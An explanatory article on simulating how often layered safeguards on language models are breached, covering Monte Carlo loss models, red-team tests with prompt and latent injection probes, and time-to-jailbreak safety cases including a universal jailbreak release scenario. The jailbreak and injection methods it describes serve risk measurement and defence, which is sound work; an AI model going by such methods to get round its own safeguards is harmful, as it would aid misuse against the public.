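# Estimating by simulation how often layered safeguards on language models are breached

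## What a breach-probability model computes

A breach-probability model estimates how often attackers will get past the safeguards around an AI system and, in most versions, the resulting losses. These systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write text in reply to a user's request. Developers add safeguards to stop the models from supplying things such as working malware, help with a weapon or other people's personal data. No safeguard stops everything, so developers usually install several, and someone then has to work out how much protection the combination gives.

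Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, list the safeguards they expect a leading AI company to use. The company trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests. An input classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, checks each request before the assistant receives it, and an output classifier checks the request and the reply together. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account. The company suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The company also pays people who report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to resist those jailbreaks.

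Other lists include safeguards deeper within the system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) includes probes that read the model's internal activations and interventions when the model picks its next words. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds access control on individual documents and a split between two models, one of which reads untrusted text but cannot act on it.

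Each mechanism on such a list is a safeguard, or a layer when it is one of several. The layers, in a fixed order, make up the stack. An attack that passes every layer and yields the harmful result is a breach. Some layers judge a single request, while bans and retraining depend on a user's history or take effect only later. The simplest breach models cover only the layers that judge single requests.

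Alotaibi and Ahmed say a deployer wants to know the residual attack success rate of the stack, meaning the share of attacks that still get through with every layer switched on. A deployer with a budget also wants to know the cost.

### Per attempt, per campaign, per year

A breach probability is meaningful only with a stated unit, which can be an attempt, a campaign, or a year. An attempt is one try at getting a harmful result through the safeguards. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker at the same goal. A yearly probability covers every attempt by every attacker during the year. The same set of safeguards can therefore have a breach probability of 0.5% per attempt and close to 100% per year.

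Papers define an "attempt" differently, so a number from one paper may not fit another paper's model. Clymer and colleagues define a "misuse attempt" as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which is closer to a campaign and could contain hundreds of prompts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attempt there is a whole operation made up of several tactics, each with its own probability, so a success rate per prompt does not belong in this kind of formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a model of this kind for cyberattacks. It multiplies the probabilities of all the techniques a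 tactic requires to get the probability of completing that tactic, and its output is an expected loss per year.

Cost has the same ambiguity. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), the US standards institute's guide to organisation-wide cyber risk, uses separate terms for the loss from each occurrence (single loss expectancy) and the total loss over a year (annualized loss expectancy). NIST notes that a moderate event that happens every week may over time be a bigger risk than a major event that happens rarely.

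### The simulation, step by step

Many breach models use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program runs the same situation thousands of times with random draws and counts the results. The basic algorithm has five steps.

1. Draw an attack type from the assumed mix of attacks.
2. Take the layers in order. At each one draw "pass" or "block", where the chance of a pass is the layer's miss rate, the share of attacks of that type that the layer fails to stop. At the first block the run ends with a loss of zero.
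3. If the attack has passed every layer, record a breach and draw a loss from a distribution of plausible losses.
4. Repeat, usually thousands of times.
5. Summarise the runs.

Step 1 matters because a layer can work well against one kind of attack and hardly at all against another. Darapaneni and colleagues give illustrative figures for a system with three layers: the model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the system's rules, and 6% of these attacks get past all three layers. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in a document that the system retrieves. The input filter barely helps against these, and 42% get through. If there are nine direct injections for every indirect one, the overall breach rate is 9.6%. With the same safeguards but equal numbers of each attack, it is 24%.

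Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, use a shorter version. They draw once to determine whether the attack succeeds against the system as configured and, if it does, draw a loss. They repeat this 10,000 times per scenario, with a fixed random seed so the results are reproducible.

Besides the breach rate, step 5 gives two summaries of financial loss. The expected loss is the average over all runs, including the many with no loss. The loss exceedance curve gives the probability that the loss is larger than each amount L, P(Loss > L). Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different curves, for example if one has frequent small losses and the other has a rare ruinous one. A firm that could not survive the ruinous loss needs the curve. None of these summaries includes false refusals, which are harmless requests that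 the layers block. In the illustrative example of Darapaneni and colleagues, input and output filters block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

### A running example

Suppose a stack has two layers, an input classifier that misses 10% of attacks and an output classifier that misses 5%. If they fail independently, the joint miss rate (the share of attacks that both fail to stop) is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% per attempt. This is the product rule, which multiplies the miss rates of any number of layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that it is the special case in which the layers' failures have zero correlation, a condition real layers may not meet.

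The loss here follows a triangular distribution, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value (the mode) and a maximum. Its probability density rises linearly to the mode and then falls linearly to the maximum. This example uses $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, the values Moulton and colleagues assign to leaks of personal data. The mean is the average of the three values, $185,000, which is far above the mode because of the long right-hand tail.

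The expected loss per attempt is then 0.005 × $185,000 = $925. No attempt ever costs $925. It costs nothing 99.5% of the time, and otherwise something between $5,000 and $500,000. Nor is $925 either of the two figures in the NIST guide: the loss per occurrence is $185,000, and the loss per year depends on how many attempts a year brings. The loss exceedance curve for one attempt runs through these points:

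| Loss larger than | Probability per attempt | Expected number of runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.50% | 50 |
| $50,000 | 0.45% | 45 |
| $100,000 | 0.36% | 36 |
| $250,000 | 0.14% | 14 |
| $400,000 | 0.02% | 2 |

If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of a breach, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5%, that comes to 4.9% for 10 attempts, 39% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000. The constant p is a strong assumption, since some harmful requests are much easier to get through than others, but repeated attempts still raise the probability of a breach. A deployer would probably make different decisions about the same safeguards if given the figure for 1,000 attempts instead of the figure for one.

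The yearly figures follow the method of Murray and colleagues. If 20 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, the expected number of breaches is 20 × 50 × 0.005 = 5. The expected annual loss is then 5 × $185,000 = $925,000, provided that each breach does new damage. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected loss but barely changes the probability of at least one breach, which is already close to 1.

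### How exact the simulated figure is

All of this can be calculated by hand, so simulation adds nothing in a case this simple. Simulation becomes useful when the miss rates are uncertain, when attackers change tactics after a block, or when one layer's failure makes another's more likely. The hand calculation then serves as a check on the program. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests for each class of attack and came within 1.5 percentage points of the exact answer.

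Whether a given number of runs is enough depends on how rare breaches are. The standard error of a simulated probability, which measures how far chance typically moves the result from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true breach probability and N is the number of runs. At a true rate of 0.5%, 10,000 runs yield about 50 breaches and a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. This is 14% of the true rate, so one simulation may well give 0.43% and the next 0.57%. With 2,000 runs, there are about 10 breaches and the relative error is 32%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and reducing the relative error to 1% at this breach rate takes about two million.

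Loss estimates are noisier still, because the size of each loss varies as well as the number of breaches. In the running example, 10,000 runs give the expected loss of $925 with a standard error of about $150, or 16%. Estimates at the far end of the exceedance curve are even less precise, because only about two runs in 10,000 end with losses above $400,000.

This kind of noise appears in published results. Moulton and colleagues tested two controls that each stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data. Both therefore received the same estimated probability of a successful attack, 1 in 52, and both used the same loss distribution. The simulated expected losses were still $3,157 and $3,685. Multiplying by hand gives about $3,560 for both. Chance can easily produce a gap as large as the simulated one in 10,000 runs, so the simulated figures are no basis for ranking the two controls.

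Extra runs remove only this error. If the output classifier in the running example misses 15% of attacks but the modeller has entered 5%, ten million runs will give a very precise estimate of 0.5% when the true figure is 1.5%. According to NIST's general guidance, a quantitative analysis is only as good as the numbers entered into it and the statistical models it uses.

### Where the inputs come from

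The simulation takes little computing time, so researchers disagree mainly about its inputs. Moulton and colleagues build the estimate from tests of individual layers, turning counts of successful attacks against each control into probabilities and losses. Clymer and colleagues model the attacker's effort and path to harm, estimating how much time the safeguards add for a would-be misuser and how many people would still go through with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed hold that only an attack on the whole stack measures what a deployer faces, because layers that run in sequence can change the input that later layers receive.

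## Turning test results into simulated losses

Moulton and colleagues argue that automated attack tests and a distribution of losses are enough to choose between safeguards. From these, a developer can calculate the loss each safeguard avoids per dollar of its cost.

Expressing test results in money can change which safeguards look worthwhile. Moulton and colleagues attacked a test system 915 times, and 849 of the attacks succeeded. Adding a filter that redacts personal data reduced the number of successes only slightly, to 798. But the filter stopped all 50 attempts to extract personal data, the most expensive kind of attack in their model, and this removed 57% of the expected loss.

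The tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. Most of the attacks come from Garak, an open-source scanner that sends prompts to a model and scores the replies automatically, so a developer can rerun them after every change. The results also describe the developer's own system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, counts this as a major advantage of red teaming (attempts to break a system), because loss tables for a whole industry would average out the differences between systems.

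### The cyber-risk method behind it

Hubbard and Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, developed the approach for ordinary computer security to replace the risk matrix, a grid on which analysts rate each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 or from low to high. An expert gives the probability that an event will happen within a set period, such as a year, and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the loss. A program then simulates thousands of years and draws the loss exceedance curve. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* provides a public version of the model, which draws the curve with and without safeguards, next to a third curve for the risk the organisation will tolerate.

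Moulton and colleagues take their success probabilities from attack tests, which are easier to check than the expert judgement Hubbard and Seiersen start from. They also simulate losses per attack rather than per year. For the size of each loss, they use triangular distributions, which Hubbard and Seiersen recommend for quantities with absolute limits. Hubbard and Seiersen usually prefer the lognormal, which has a long right-hand tail and no upper limit. The cost of a data leak has no obvious limit, but Moulton and colleagues' model caps it at $500,000.

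### Three safeguards on a small retrieval system

The test system used retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searched a document store for text similar to the question and passed any close match to the language model. If nothing was similar enough, the model answered alone. The store held 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, a much smaller model trained on the larger one's output.

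Moulton and colleagues wrote their own attack for personal data and took four other families of attacks, called probes, from the default settings of the scanner Garak. Prompt injection is direct, while latent injection is indirect and hidden in retrieved text. In attack generation, a second model writes prompts meant to provoke particular failures. Divergence is meant to make the model repeat strings the attacker supplies.

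They ran every family once on the unprotected system and once with each of three safeguards:

- Access control decides from the attributes of the user and the request whether the system may retrieve a document. The researchers modelled it by making the personal data unreachable.
- Redaction uses Microsoft's Presidio software to find and replace names and other sensitive details in retrieved text before the model reads it.
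- NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, checks each finished reply against a policy and substitutes a safe reply if the original breaks a rule.

The table gives the number of successful attacks in each configuration and the loss the researchers assigned to a success. They took the loss values from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches.

| Attack | Attempts | No safeguard | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails | Loss per success (minimum / most likely / maximum) |
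|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | $5,000 / $50,000 / $500,000 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 | $1,000 / $20,000 / $200,000 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | $1,000 / $10,000 / $150,000 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $500 / $5,000 / $100,000 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 | $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 |

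Laplace's rule of succession turns these counts into probabilities. After s successes in n attempts, it estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the test, and it is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. No successes in 50 attempts gives 1/52, or 1.9%, and 50 successes in 50 gives 51/52, or 98.1%. Moulton and colleagues call the rule conservative, which is fair for a safeguard that stopped every attempt, since an estimate of zero would be too optimistic. But the rule also lowers high rates, so it makes the unprotected system look slightly safer than it was in the test.

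The simulation then makes 10,000 runs for each attack type and configuration. The total loss for a configuration is the sum of its average losses from the five attack types. The return on control is the reduction in this total divided by the cost of the safeguard. Moulton and colleagues assume that each of the three safeguards costs $30,000 a year, so the returns differ only because the safeguards reduce losses by different amounts.

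| Configuration | Simulated expected loss | Same figure by hand | Reported return on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $313,712 | $313,645 | n/a |
| Access control | $18,966 | $19,200 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $134,458 | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | $312,256 | $313,746 | 0.05 |

### Checking the arithmetic

The hand calculation multiplies each success probability by the mean of the corresponding loss distribution and adds the five products. For personal data on the unprotected system, 51/52 × $185,000 is $181,442, and the simulation gave $181,223. All four hand-calculated totals are within 1.3% of the simulated ones. The reported returns match those computed from the simulated totals, except for two that differ by 0.01.

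So the simulation adds nothing to the expected loss except noise. *The Rapid Risk Audit*, a chapter from the second edition of Hubbard and Seiersen's book, brings in Monte Carlo simulation only after a simpler model has produced the average, in order to show the spread of possible losses. For a single attack, though, even the spread has a formula. P(Loss > L) is the success probability times the chance that a triangular loss is larger than L. For any L above the most likely value, that chance is

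(maximum − L)² / ((maximum − minimum) × (maximum − most likely value)).

A leak of personal data costs more than $400,000 in 4.5% of cases. The probability of such a loss is therefore 4.4% per attack without a safeguard and 0.09% with access control or redaction. Each of these safeguards divides every probability on the curve by 51, because Moulton and colleagues use the same distribution of losses from a leak with or without the safeguard. A redaction filter that missed one name in a hundred would make leaks smaller as well as rarer, which this model cannot represent. Simulation would be more useful for the combined loss from all five attack types, whose distribution is hard to work out by hand, but they publish a separate curve for each type instead.

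The return of 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails is also noise. No attack type had fewer successes with the guardrails than without them, and divergence attacks had five more, so the expected loss, calculated by hand, rises by $102. But the simulated total falls by $1,456. Most of that fall, $1,146, comes from personal data attacks, which have a success probability of 0.98 in both configurations. With 10,000 runs for each attack type, the standard error of the difference between two such totals is about $1,800.

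Moulton and colleagues used the same random seed in every configuration, but a shared seed removes noise from a comparison only if corresponding runs also receive the same random numbers. If those runs had received the same numbers, access control and redaction would have had identical losses for personal data, but their losses were $3,157 and $3,685.

The expected loss that remains for both safeguards, about $3,560 by hand, comes entirely from the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds, because neither safeguard let through any of the 50 attempts. If the safeguards had stopped all of 500 attempts, the remaining loss would have been $369. The figure therefore depends more on the number of attempts than on the quality of the safeguard. It is also not a worst case, because a 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 5.8%, three times Laplace's estimate.

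Chance also affects the attack counts. Moulton and colleagues describe the extra successes under access control, eight for divergence and one for attack generation, as minor trade-offs. Repeated runs of the same test often differ by this much, so the extra successes are weak evidence of a trade-off.

The return on control is a gross figure, so a value of 1 means that the safeguard breaks even. Hubbard and Seiersen subtract 1 to put break-even at zero. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* gives an equivalent formula, (ALE × M − C)/C, where ALE is the expected annual loss, M is the fraction of it that the safeguard removes and C is the cost. The institute criticises this formula for leaving out crucial factors. On this scale the three returns are 8.83, 4.97 and −0.95. Even if the small simulated benefit of the guardrails were real, a buyer would lose 95 cents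 of every dollar spent on them.

### Adding a year's attacks

The $30,000 cost covers a year, while the losses are for one attack of each type. The reported returns are therefore correct only if each of the five types of attack happens exactly once a year.

Standard practice in computer security is to put both on a yearly basis. According to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a safeguard is worth buying if it reduces the annual loss by more than it costs. With several types of attack, the annual loss is a sum:

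expected annual loss = λ₁p₁m₁ + λ₂p₂m₂ + …

Here λ is the number of attacks of one type in a year, p is the probability that each succeeds, and m is the mean loss from a success. With a hundred rounds of the five attacks in a year, access control would avoid $29 million in losses and its return would be 982.

To plot the curve for a year, a program first draws the number of attacks, often from a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts around a known average. It then simulates each attack as before and adds up the losses. It should also draw a new success probability for each simulated year, because the tests leave that probability uncertain. If attackers make 100 attempts on the personal data in a year and the probability is fixed at 1/52, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. If the program instead draws the probability from the distribution behind Laplace's rule, the chance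 is 66%, because most of the plausible probabilities after 0 successes in 50 tests are below 1/52.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a calculation of this kind for attacks on ordinary software flaws. It combines a yearly incident frequency with a lognormal distribution of losses, fitted to each industry's published median and 95th percentile. The lognormal allows for the most extreme losses, which a triangular distribution with a fixed maximum would exclude, but it still understates them, as the paper acknowledges.

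For language models, frequency is the hardest input to find. A red-team success rate doesn't measure it, because red teaming tests how a system fails under a chosen amount of pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore multiplies severity by probability and usage, and uses performance evaluations to estimate how often a system fails in expected conditions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses past software and security incidents to estimate what failures by AI agents might cost, but does not treat them as direct evidence of how often claims will arise.

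Estimates that do include frequency can have extremely wide ranges. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts the total risk at $103 million, with a low estimate of $8.8 million and a high estimate of $1.7 billion. Moulton and colleagues give their totals to the nearest dollar, with no range.

A developer who cannot estimate how often attacks happen can still calculate how often they must happen for a safeguard to save more than it costs. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a Monte Carlo model of the return from using language models in security work, similarly derives the highest breach rate at which adoption is still worthwhile. By Moulton and colleagues' figures, access control pays for itself if a full round of the five attacks happens more than once in about ten years, and redaction if more than once in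 six. A public chatbot very probably faces attacks more often than that, so this decision does not require a precise frequency.

### How far the ranking holds

The ranking of the safeguards is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Moulton and colleagues say they want to compare safeguards under identical conditions, and an attack frequency common to all the safeguards cancels out of that comparison. The mix of attacks also has little effect on the ranking. Redaction would overtake access control only if there were more than 20 attempts at attack generation for every injection, and its advantage on attack generation rests on 0 successful attacks in 25, compared with 2 for access control. If personal data is the only concern, the two safeguards tie.

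The assumption of equal costs matters more. Access control avoids 1.64 times as much loss as redaction, so if redaction costs $30,000 and access control costs more than about $49,000, redaction gives the better return.

The return on control doesn't account for the useful work a safeguard prevents. The modelled access control made the personal data unreachable, but in a real company some staff need those records. If a developer switched the service off, again at a cost of $30,000, every attack would fail. Laplace's rule would still give an expected loss of $5,442, and the return would be 10.3, higher than for any of the three safeguards.

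*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measures one such drawback in models that face injected instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 30.7% of the instructions and ignored 22.7%, which the paper counts as a loss of fidelity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, carried out 18.2% but ignored 31.2%. A return calculated from the attack success rate alone would include Sonnet's greater resistance to attack but omit its greater loss of fidelity.

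These rates also show how weak the unprotected system was, since all 500 prompt injections succeeded against it. OpenAI's figures for its newest model, quoted in *Exstill* (2026), are lower still. An estimated 8.5% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, across fifteen attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks differ from Garak's, so these percentages cannot simply replace those in the table. But if 15% of prompt injections succeeded against a better model, the expected loss per injection would be about $8,000 instead of $54,000, and no safeguard could save more than that. Access control's lead over redaction comes entirely from the two kinds of injection, so it would probably shrink too.

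The experiment ran the same probes in every configuration, so nobody tried to get around a particular safeguard. The paper's conclusion still describes the tests as a trial of resilience against evolving attacks. The lack of targeted attacks may not matter much for access control and personal data, since no prompt can extract a record that the system never retrieves. The result for redaction is more doubtful, because redaction depends on software recognising sensitive details, and a file of names and social security numbers is probably an easy test. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by using attacks that adapt over several turns of a conversation. It also scores the severity of each disclosure instead of only counting successes, although the scores are not in dollars.

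NeMo Guardrails' last-place result applies only to the configuration tested. Moulton and colleagues say that tuning, broader policies or an earlier check might improve its results. Research on conventional security gives another reason not to apply one system's ranking to another. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (2022), a transport company reduced its ransomware risk most by improving its malware defences, while a clothing retailer gained most from configuration management. The average reductions in that report ranged from 7% to 35%, far below the 94% for access control and 57% for redaction here.

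The experiment offers little help with layered safeguards because Moulton and colleagues tested each safeguard alone, though the paper's abstract mentions layered defences. Multiplying the miss rates for access control and redaction gives a joint miss rate for personal data of 1/52 × 1/52, or 1 in 2,704, and an expected loss of $68. But both fractions come from the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds, so the $68 rests on two assumptions, and no test of the pair supports it.

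*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) compares sets of defences. It scores each step of an attack with the exploitability measure from CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, and lets defences at one step affect the next. When defences make it harder to compromise the prompt, the score for the next step, delivering and executing that prompt, falls from 3.89 to 2.22 even if that step has no safeguard of its own. But the researchers chose the rule linking the two steps rather than measuring the link by attacking a system.

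## Modelling attacker effort and the path to harm

Moulton and colleagues' simulation counts a loss as soon as one attack succeeds. That fits a leak of personal data, where the reply itself does the damage, much better than it fits weapon-making. An amateur trying to cause a large-scale disaster with an AI assistant's help may need hundreds of answers over several months and would still have practical work to do afterwards, so a single answer that gets past the safeguards brings this person only slightly closer.

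Clymer and colleagues therefore treat safeguards as delays. A determined person may eventually get around a refusal, a blocked reply or a ban, but each takes hours or days, and an amateur has limited time. On this view, how much a breach matters depends on what it lets the attacker do, and safeguards work if most attackers give up before they can do it.

The best argument for this view is that time still separates strong safeguards from weak ones when both eventually fail. If testers can try for as long as they like, the success rate for each request can end up near 100% for both, but the hours spent will differ. Time is also a common unit for safeguards that act in different ways. A ban doesn't make the next prompt less likely to work, so success rates don't reflect its effect, but it delays the user by the days needed to set up a new account. A developer can also compare the time that safeguards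 add with the time that the assistant saves. If jailbreaking takes longer than doing the work without help, the assistant is of little use to the attacker, and experts could probably see this without modelling it.

The approach suits harms that take weeks or months, need many requests and have few possible routes. Clymer and colleagues wrote parts of their argument with pathogen development in mind. They say their method is hard to justify where a few requests are enough for serious harm, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond. Harms with many routes, such as malware, are difficult because no set of test requests covers every route. For these they suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If people cannot jailbreak the assistant for that task, they probably cannot do so for the others.

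The attacker in the model is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer who uses the model has to argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk by helping experts or states.

### Measuring the time

Experts first write harmful requests that represent each stage of the route to harm. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer these requests with its safeguards on. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-team member, showing the number of requests fulfilled against time spent.

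Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be better than real novices at evading safeguards, so that the measured times are more likely to be too short than too long. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers should own no shares in the company. They can start with the easiest requests, buy jailbreaks on black markets and submit an answer for grading every five minutes without penalty.

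Account bans need to be tested separately because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be noisy. In the main test, the developer bans nobody, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second red team tries to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust that time to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

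If the developer retrained the safeguards only once a day during the test, a tester who found a universal jailbreak (a method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards) could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, three in the paper's example. So the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

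The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. This gives E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a random variable because some attackers will succeed much sooner than others.

### From time to expected damage

The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The density f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t. The integral is therefore the average success probability over all attackers.

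Only p(t) changes between scenarios. Experts estimate p_none, the curve for attackers with no AI assistant. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre, the curve with an assistant that has no safeguards. The curve with safeguards, p_post, follows from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the attacker reaches the same point E(r) days later, with the same chance of success.

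Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker makes three requests a day and that getting past the safeguards adds a third of a day to each request.

| Requests | Days without safeguards | Extra days to evade them | Total days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 2% |
| 180 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 10% |
| 360 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 20% |

Suppose also that 60% of attackers give up after 30 days, 30% after 60 days and 10% after 120 days. Without safeguards, their average chance of success is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.2%. With safeguards, it is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If there are ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage, the annual risk falls from $62 million to $19 million. The safeguards block no request permanently and only double the time needed, but they remove more than two-thirds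 of the risk because most attackers give up early, when their chance of success is still low.

Clymer and colleagues focus on uplift, the risk the assistant adds (R_post − R_none). If attackers without an assistant have chances of success of 0.2%, 1% and 4% after 30, 60 and 120 days, R_none is $8.2 million. The uplift is then $10.8 million with safeguards and $53.8 million without them.

The equation for R_none in the May 2025 version of the paper appears to contain a misprint. It uses the curve p_pre, although the definitions just above it introduce p_none for this purpose. Taken literally, the equation would make the uplift in the example $19 million − $62 million, or −$43 million, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the assistant look safer than no assistant.

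The correct equation could also give a negative uplift. If evasion took long enough, p_post would fall below p_none, which would imply that the assistant prevents harm. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant in that case, so a developer can avoid this error by taking the higher of the two curves at each point.

The spread of E(r) matters as well as its average. If one attacker in ten has a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the average chance of success in the example rises from 1.9% to 2.33%, and the uplift grows by 40%, to $15.1 million. A red team of a few dozen people could easily miss a jailbreak that one attacker in a hundred will find or buy.

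### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly.
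6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing much from more.

They accept that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. That takes some care, because several of the likely errors would understate it. A capable assistant may increase the number of attempts by attracting people who would otherwise never have tried. Attackers share jailbreaks, so one person's success can shorten another's work. An attacker who finds some requests hard to get through may look those answers up elsewhere and finish sooner than assumption 5 implies.

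The paper calls this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warns readers to treat the results cautiously where a decision depends on the model's details. Combining several pessimistic inputs does not fully solve the problem of uncertainty, because a developer whose estimates are always alarming will restrict harmless uses and may stop taking the estimates seriously.

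### A jailbreak released during deployment

The model can also show how much time a developer has if the safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak while the assistant is in use:

1. The program draws random start dates for the attempts and fixes a date for the release.
2. Until the release, each attacker's chance of success follows p_post.
3. On the release date, the program finds the point on p_pre with the same chance of success. The attacker carries on from there at the faster, unprotected pace.
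4. For each day, the program multiplies each attempt's chance of success by the probability that the attacker's effort lasts exactly that long. It adds up the results and converts them to an annual risk.
5. It repeats the simulation many times and combines the runs.

In the invented example, an attacker might be 60 days into an attempt when the jailbreak appears. The chance of success so far is 2%, which a user facing no safeguards would have reached after 30 days. After another 30 days of work, the attacker's total chance is 10%, the same as that user's at 60 days. The paper's printed pseudo-code would give 12%, because it adds the earlier 2% to a figure that already includes it. If the program behind the published chart has the same error, the chart overstates the risk after the jailbreak appears.

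In the paper's example, the annual risk rises after the release and crosses the developer's threshold three months later. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer needs one month to notice the problem and correct it, by repairing the safeguards or, at worst, by restricting access. That leaves two months to spare. But they say the one month is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's parameters. The delay exists because attackers still have a lot of work to do after the safeguards fail, so there would be almost no delay for a harm that takes a few days. The length of the delay also depends on how far below the threshold the risk started.

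The simulation needs three more assumptions. The first is that an assistant whose safeguards are broken behaves exactly like the unprotected version, which is the worst case. The second is that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the current chance of success and on which assistant is available, which lets the program move attackers from one curve to the other. The third is that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This last assumption is the hardest to believe, because a widely publicised jailbreak would probably attract new attackers, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

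Noticing the jailbreak in time depends on continuous red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues want testers to keep searching throughout deployment, with months to work and access to any jailbreaks for sale, so that the risk estimate changes before many real attackers benefit.

### Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Two papers from December 2025 model in much more detail how criminals and states cause harm with AI assistance. Neither estimates how often safeguards fail, because both assume that attackers already have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues set out a general method for estimating the risk from AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a larger team led by Murray, applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

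Murray and colleagues estimate a probability for each step of an attack, while Clymer and colleagues estimate time. Murray and colleagues argue that probabilities are easier to combine than time, money and knowledge, which have no common unit, and that probabilities apply to more kinds of risk. They regard the two approaches as complementary and let the resources an attack requires influence other inputs, such as how many attacks a group can make.

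Each attack scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose boxes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on others. The boxes include the four factors of the yearly risk formula, among them the number of attackers and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success breaks down further into steps such as gaining initial access and moving through the victim's computer network, which are taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

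The steps combine in one of three ways, illustrated here with two steps that have success probabilities of 30% and 20%. If the attacker needs both, the probabilities multiply to give 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both independently, the probability of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If either is enough but trying one rules out the other, the probability depends on which step the attacker chooses and is at most 30%.

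The chances of success at each step of an attack can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because the experts estimate each chance given that the attacker has completed the step before. The estimates can therefore reflect how a skilled group's advantage at one stage carries over to the next. This works only if the experts think conditionally, which is difficult when an attack repeats a step, such as moving through the network, several times.

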